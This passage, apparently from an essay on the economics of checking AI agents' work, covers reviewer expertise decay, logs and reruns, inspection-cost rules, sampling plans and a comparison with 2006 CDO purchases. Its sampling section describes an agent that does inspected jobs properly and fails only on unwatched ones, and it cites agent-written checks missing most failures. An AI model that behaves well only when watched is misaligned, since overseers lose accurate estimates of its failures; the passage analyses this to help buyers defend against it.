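Here E is time spent on formal education, W on routine work, and P on simulated practice. The factor σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the simulation resembles real work. The exponent γ is the relative importance of theory, δ is the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise fades.

If education and practice stay constant, expertise (S) settles where the gain equals the loss, at a level proportional to (W + σP)^(1 − γ). If γ is 0.5, cutting practice by three quarters eventually halves expertise. The model also sets the human cost of checking a task at the wage times the time until feedback arrives, divided by S, so halving expertise doubles that cost.

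The decline would be slow. If expertise fades at 10% a year, it would be down by only about 20% after five years and 32% after ten. A company could save money for years before noticing that its reviewers were missing more errors.

These values of γ and d are illustrative, and Catalini and colleagues derive the decline from theory. They cite work by Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. That finding supports the premise that juniors are getting less practice, but it doesn't show that reviewers of AI work have become worse at checking it.

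A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in the work they check, much as it might test an AI checker, but this takes time. If reviewers used to catch 80% of planted errors, the company would need to plant about 110 more to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%.

Experts may also speed up their own replacement by correcting an agent's work, because their corrections can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Vendors' contracts partly prevent it. Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on business customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI's agreement requires the customer's explicit consent to do so. But a company can still train its own systems on the corrections, and developers can hire experts to produce them.

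The most hopeful answer is that AI could train reviewers as well as replace juniors. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the same research from Catalini's own school, suggests that people could use AI as a "sandbox" to compress years of experience into months. The paper itself predicts that simulated practice will be far more efficient than traditional training, but this is hard to reconcile with its equation, in which an hour of simulation is worth at most an hour of real work.

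If a junior's routine work falls from 20 hours a week to 5, and an hour of simulation is half as useful as an hour of real work, replacing the lost practice takes 30 hours of simulation a week. It would still take 15 hours if simulation were as useful as real work. The routine work produced something the company could sell, but somebody has to pay for the simulation. A single company may hesitate to, since the trained reviewer can leave for a competitor.

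### Logs and second runs

AI work is much easier to check than a mortgage security in one respect. Many of the subprime loans had little documentation, and no one could later reconstruct what a borrower had earned in 2005. The system that runs an agent can record every command it runs, file it opens and message it sends. If the agent reports that it based a study on 300 documents, a short script can show that it opened only 180. When a figure is wrong, the reviewer can trace it to the step where the error began and look for other results that depend on that step.

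Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such "observability" because it could let an expert notice trouble without repeating the whole job. A log can prove that the agent read a document, but it can't settle whether the agent judged the document well. The log of a long job may also take hours to read, so it is most useful for specific questions that a script or a search can answer.

The buyer can also run the whole task again, which would be far too expensive with a human analyst. Suppose a study contains 100 figures. The agent always misreads five of them and has a 5% chance of getting each of the other 95 wrong. A single run then has about ten wrong figures. Two separate runs disagree on about nine, and the buyer can correct nearly all the random errors by checking those nine by hand instead of all 100. About five errors remain, because neither a second run nor a third would reveal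 the figures that the agent always misreads.

Reruns are safe only when the agent works on a copy, because otherwise it might pay a supplier twice. When the work is a study, the buyer can learn more from a second run by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents. If the agent then recommends a different investment, its first recommendation was too fragile to act on.

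## How much checking is worth paying for, task by task?

Logs, second runs, planted errors and expert reviews all cost money, so the buyer has to decide which are worth paying for on each job. That depends mainly on how often the work is bad, how much of the bad work each check would catch, and how much a failure would cost.

### When an inspection pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a job is bad and d the share of bad jobs that an inspection catches. L is the loss the buyer avoids by catching one, and c is the cost of the inspection. On average, inspecting pays when

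p × d × L > c

*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) traces a version of this rule to the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. He wrote in 1986 that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Deming's version is the same rule with d set to 100%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads figures from financial documents. Under that condition, no single confidence threshold suits every figure, because some errors cost far more than others.

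Buyers can easily overestimate d, because finding an error and correcting it are separate steps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of those. Together the two steps remove only 64% of the detectable errors, and none of the kinds the AI can't detect.

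Checks written by the agent can do much worse. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested checks that the coding agent Codex wrote alongside its own programs. In four of five settings, the checks missed 52% to 89% of the failures, so d was between 11% and 48%. In the fifth, they caught all eight failures. The missed failures weren't especially hard to detect, since in three of the settings a rule based on the program's outcome missed less than 10% of failures.

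The cost c includes the reviewer's time, rework, false alarms and often a fixed cost for setting up the check, which is spread over all the jobs that use it. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) gives an example in which a system costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per job, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the system has to save 67 hours per job if the company uses it on ten jobs, but only 14 if it uses it on fifty.

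### How long to look

An inspection can also be short or long. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a job contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With the loss L also measured in minutes, the reviewer should check for

V = κ × ln(p × L / κ)

minutes, and not at all if p is below κ/L. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and catching it saves 590 minutes of later work. Checking then pays only if more than 0.85% of jobs are bad. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each job if 10% are bad, and about 4 minutes if 2% are.

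In both cases, 0.85% of the jobs still get through with an error. A better agent therefore saves the reviewer time without reducing errors in the accepted work, until the agent is so good that the reviewer can stop checking. This result depends on the assumed shape of the search and holds only roughly under some of the other shapes Lijo tried. But it explains why a company can buy a much better model and see about as many errors as before.

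The reviewer also needs a realistic estimate of p. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs against company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it skipped checking entirely in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed one, so the whole difference came from checking less.

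The experiment used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people. In Lijo's model, for anyone who checks, believing that an agent is ten times as reliable as it really is can cost almost five times as much as the opposite mistake. A buyer who wants to stop checking at the 0.85% threshold first needs about 350 inspected jobs without an error, by the 3/n calculation.

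### A bug fix and a research project

The figures in these two cases are invented.

| | Bug fix | Three-month research project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the work is bad (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of bad work that inspection catches (d) | 80% | 30% |
| Loss avoided by catching it (L) | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Average loss that inspection prevents (p × d × L) | $80 | $60,000 |
| Cost of inspection (c) | $40 | $150,000 |
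| Worth inspecting for the buyer alone? | Yes | No |

The bug fix remains worth inspecting until the agent's failure rate drops below 5%, which the buyer's own record could confirm within weeks.

The research project has much more at stake, but the inspection is expensive and misses most problems. If a bad result would also do $5 million of harm to other people, for instance by sending other laboratories in the wrong direction, the total loss from a bad result would rise to $7 million. The inspection would then prevent $210,000 of loss on average, more than its $150,000 cost. The buyer may still skip it, because the buyer pays the full cost and other people get most of the benefit. If the buyer were liable for 60% of the outside harm, or $3 million, the inspection would break even for the buyer.

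A buyer who decides not to inspect the project still faces an average loss of $200,000, so if the project is worth less than that to them, it is better not to commission it. The rule is also based on average losses, but a company that would go bankrupt after a $2 million loss has good reason to pay more than $60,000 for inspection.

The buyer can also apply the rule to each part of the inspection. Suppose repeating the central analysis costs $20,000 and would catch 15% of bad projects. It prevents $30,000 in losses on average, so it pays for itself. The rest of the inspection costs $130,000 and catches only another 15%, so the buyer should leave it out.

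### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In the simplest version of their model, each task has a number i between 0 and 1 that shows how hard it is to automate. Each task also has two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power and the knowledge available to use it, w is the wage, t is the feedback delay, and S is the reviewer's stock of experience. Companies automate a task when the cost of automating it is below w. They verify the result when the cost of verifying it is below the verification budget B, the most they are willing to pay for safety. For a buyer who follows the inspection rule, B is p × d × L.

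The two comparisons divide work into four regimes.

| | Verification costs less than the budget | Verification costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Automation costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and people can afford to check it | Runaway risk zone: agents do the work and nobody can afford to check it |
| Automation costs more than the wage | Artisan zone: people do work that is easy to verify | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is hard to verify |

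Growing computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but doesn't improve human verification, so work in the pure tacit zone moves into the runaway risk zone. Stricter liability can move some of that work to the left by raising the budget for checking, and better monitoring can do the same by shortening the feedback delay.

Catalini and colleagues treat verification as responsibility for the outcome, which lasts until the outcome is known, even if reading the work takes an hour. With the same reviewer and wage, work whose outcome is known after a year therefore costs 52 times as much to verify as work whose outcome is known after a week. This is reasonable for someone who guarantees an investment, but it overstates the cost of catching ordinary mistakes. An analyst can recalculate a market study's figures in two days without waiting to see how the market develops.

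The three economists assume these relationships without testing them. They take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and don't measure how much work falls into each zone. The model can therefore help show the direction of a change's effect, but not how large the runaway risk zone is today.

The name "runaway risk" can also mislead, because the cost comparison ignores how often agents fail. If an agent fails at one in a million $10 jobs, spending $1 to inspect each job wastes money, yet the jobs still fall in the runaway risk zone. The model accounts for this later by making the damage from unverified work depend on how far agents have drifted from what people want. Tasks in that zone are therefore not worth paying to check, but they may or may not be dangerous.

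### Checking a sample

In the model, each task is either verified or not, but Catalini and colleagues expect reviewers to resort to sampling as the volume of work grows. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items in a group to judge a characteristic of the whole group.

Sampling is surprisingly hard to justify when the failure rate is known and steady. If the buyer inspects a share f of the jobs, the average gain per job is

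f × (p × d × L − c)

This is largest at 100% when the bracket is positive and at zero when it is negative, never in between. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this Deming's "all-or-none rule". *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) includes an example that illustrates the rule, though it was meant to show the savings from sampling. In the example, 4% of parts were defective, and each defective part that got through cost $30. A military sampling plan cost $1.36 per part and full inspection cost $1.60, but accepting everything would have cost only $1.20 (4% of $30).

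Brown and Rutemiller explain that the purpose of sampling is to guard against a sudden rise in the defect rate. Suppose an agent writes twenty reports a week, with the same d, L and c as the bug fix. Normally 2% of the reports are bad, so an inspection costs $40 and prevents an average of $16 in losses. Inspecting two reports a week then loses a net $48 a week, or about $2,500 a year.

Then an update raises the failure rate to 20%, which makes each inspection worth $160. Each sampled report now has a 16% chance of revealing an error, so the buyer finds one after about three weeks on average and starts inspecting every report. If the problem would otherwise have stayed hidden for six months, finding it early is worth about $55,000. Sampling also causes one or two false alarms a year. Even if each leads to a week of full inspection, sampling pays for itself if such a jump happens more often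 than about once every sixteen years.

The military plan had similar rules for changing the level of inspection. Two rejected batches among the last five led to tighter standards, and ten accepted batches in a row could lead to smaller samples. A buyer of AI work could do the same, but should return to the larger sample whenever the model changes.

A sample can be too small to save any work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested how many transactions people should audit before and after a company lets software decide the rest. On one dataset, auditing 10% minimized the total workload, at 23.2% of all transactions reviewed by people. Auditing only 5% raised the total to 27.0%, because the company took longer to collect enough evidence to trust the software. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. On two other datasets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything.

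Some of the sample should be random even if reviewers also choose jobs that look important. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends this combination because only the random part shows reliably whether things are getting better or worse.

### When a sample isn't enough

Checking a sample usually misses rare failures. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. Inspecting 260 parts from a batch of 1,000 raises the chance that the batch is defect-free from 99.6% to only 99.7%.

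Agents also fail on some runs of a task and not on others. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a task that an agent completed in all 32 runs but did damage in four of them. An auditor who checked only one run would have missed the damage seven times out of eight. On several other tasks the agent did no damage in eight runs, which is still consistent with a damage rate of up to 37%.

When a failure would be very costly, though, the buyer needs to prevent it, not just estimate how common such failures are. Suppose one job in 1,000 would cause a $10 million loss, and a $500 inspection catches 80% of these failures. Each inspection prevents $8,000 of losses on average, so the buyer should inspect every job. Inspecting only 10% of jobs gives up nine tenths of that benefit, and those inspections will probably find no such failures before one causes a loss.

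Sampling also fails if the agent can tell which jobs the buyer will inspect. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 jobs are bad. A random sample of 100 would contain five of them on average. If the agent does the inspected jobs properly and fails only on the others, the sample contains none, and the buyer concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3% when it is actually 5%. The same error can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the buyer always inspects the largest orders and the agent happens to fail on small ones.

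### Which work resembles a CDO purchase?

The inspection rule helps explain why investors in 2006 didn't look inside the securities. An investor who bought $10 million of a AAA tranche and expected to lose half of that if it defaulted faced an average loss of $9,500 at the historical AAA default rate of 0.19%. Perfectly inspecting the 4,000 bonds in Coval and colleagues' simulated CDO-squared would therefore have been worth at most $2.38 per bond. If the investor had put the chance of default at 20%, an inspection that caught half the bad tranches would have been worth $500,000.

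Not inspecting was therefore a sensible decision based on a bad estimate of p taken from the rating. Buyers of AI work face the same danger when they take p from somebody else, can't correct it through experience, and can't inspect cheaply or well enough to make up for a bad estimate.

| Kind of work | Repetition | Feedback delay | Strength of available checks | Size of loss | Like a 2006 CDO purchase? |
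|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | Many jobs a week | Usually days | Moderate: tests catch many faults | Usually small | No, except for hidden security faults |
| Large software migration | Once in several years | Days for crashes, years for lost records | Strong for data, weaker for design | Large, and may reach customers | Partly |
| Mathematical proof | Often a single job | None once a computer has checked it | Very strong if the statement is right | Usually small | No |
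| Market or legal analysis | A few a year | Months or years | Strong for figures and quotations, weak for conclusions | As large as the decision that depends on it | Yes, if a large decision depends on it |
| Months of research | Very rare | Often years | Weak, or nearly as expensive as the research | Large, and partly borne by others | Yes, most of all |

For routine code, the main difficulty is finding enough reviewers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations often relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the result. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*,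 cites a study in support of a similar view, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

When reviewers are scarce, inspecting one change delays another, so the cost of an inspection, c, is higher than the reviewer's pay. The buyer may then have to accept more small faults, but will soon see most of them.

A migration is rare and expensive to get wrong, as a CDO purchase was, and the buyer has few if any earlier ones to learn from. But a full check of the records protects the data however often the agent fails. The CDO comparison fits better for qualities that can't be checked this way, such as how easy the new design will be to extend. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing an agent's many possible sequences of actions is too expensive for most organisations, so somebody also needs to supervise the migration while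 it runs.

A buyer of mathematical proofs doesn't need to know the agent's track record, because a proof checker rejects the bad proofs. Even if 90% of the proofs are wrong, the buyer loses only the cost of the failed attempts.

Market and legal analyses vary more. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks, gives some idea of how long such work takes to review. In the figures that Lijo cites, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Even if the draft were instant and perfect, an expert who reviews it could therefore be at most 3.7 times as fast.

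GDPval's calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every problem. With a legal analysis, the reviewer can confirm that each cited case exists and supports the point, but may not learn whether the argument would persuade a court unless there is a dispute. This hardly matters if the analysis is one of several inputs to a small decision. But a company that buys a competitor because of the analysis is relying on a main conclusion it couldn't check, much as structured-finance investors did.

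Research projects that last months come closest to the CDO because every quantity in the rule is unfavourable or unknown. Even if twelve independent projects had no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A buyer running four projects a year would need three years to complete twelve, and the developer would replace the model several times in that period. Spending more on the agent can't replace inspection either. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that extra computing is useful only when a suitable check can show that it made the result more correct.

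The buyer can improve these odds by dividing the project into stages, each with a result that someone can reproduce before the next begins. In the invented case, the full inspection would be worth its cost to the buyer alone if staging the project raised the share of bad work the inspection catches from 30% to more than 75%, or cut the inspection's cost from $150,000 to less than $60,000.
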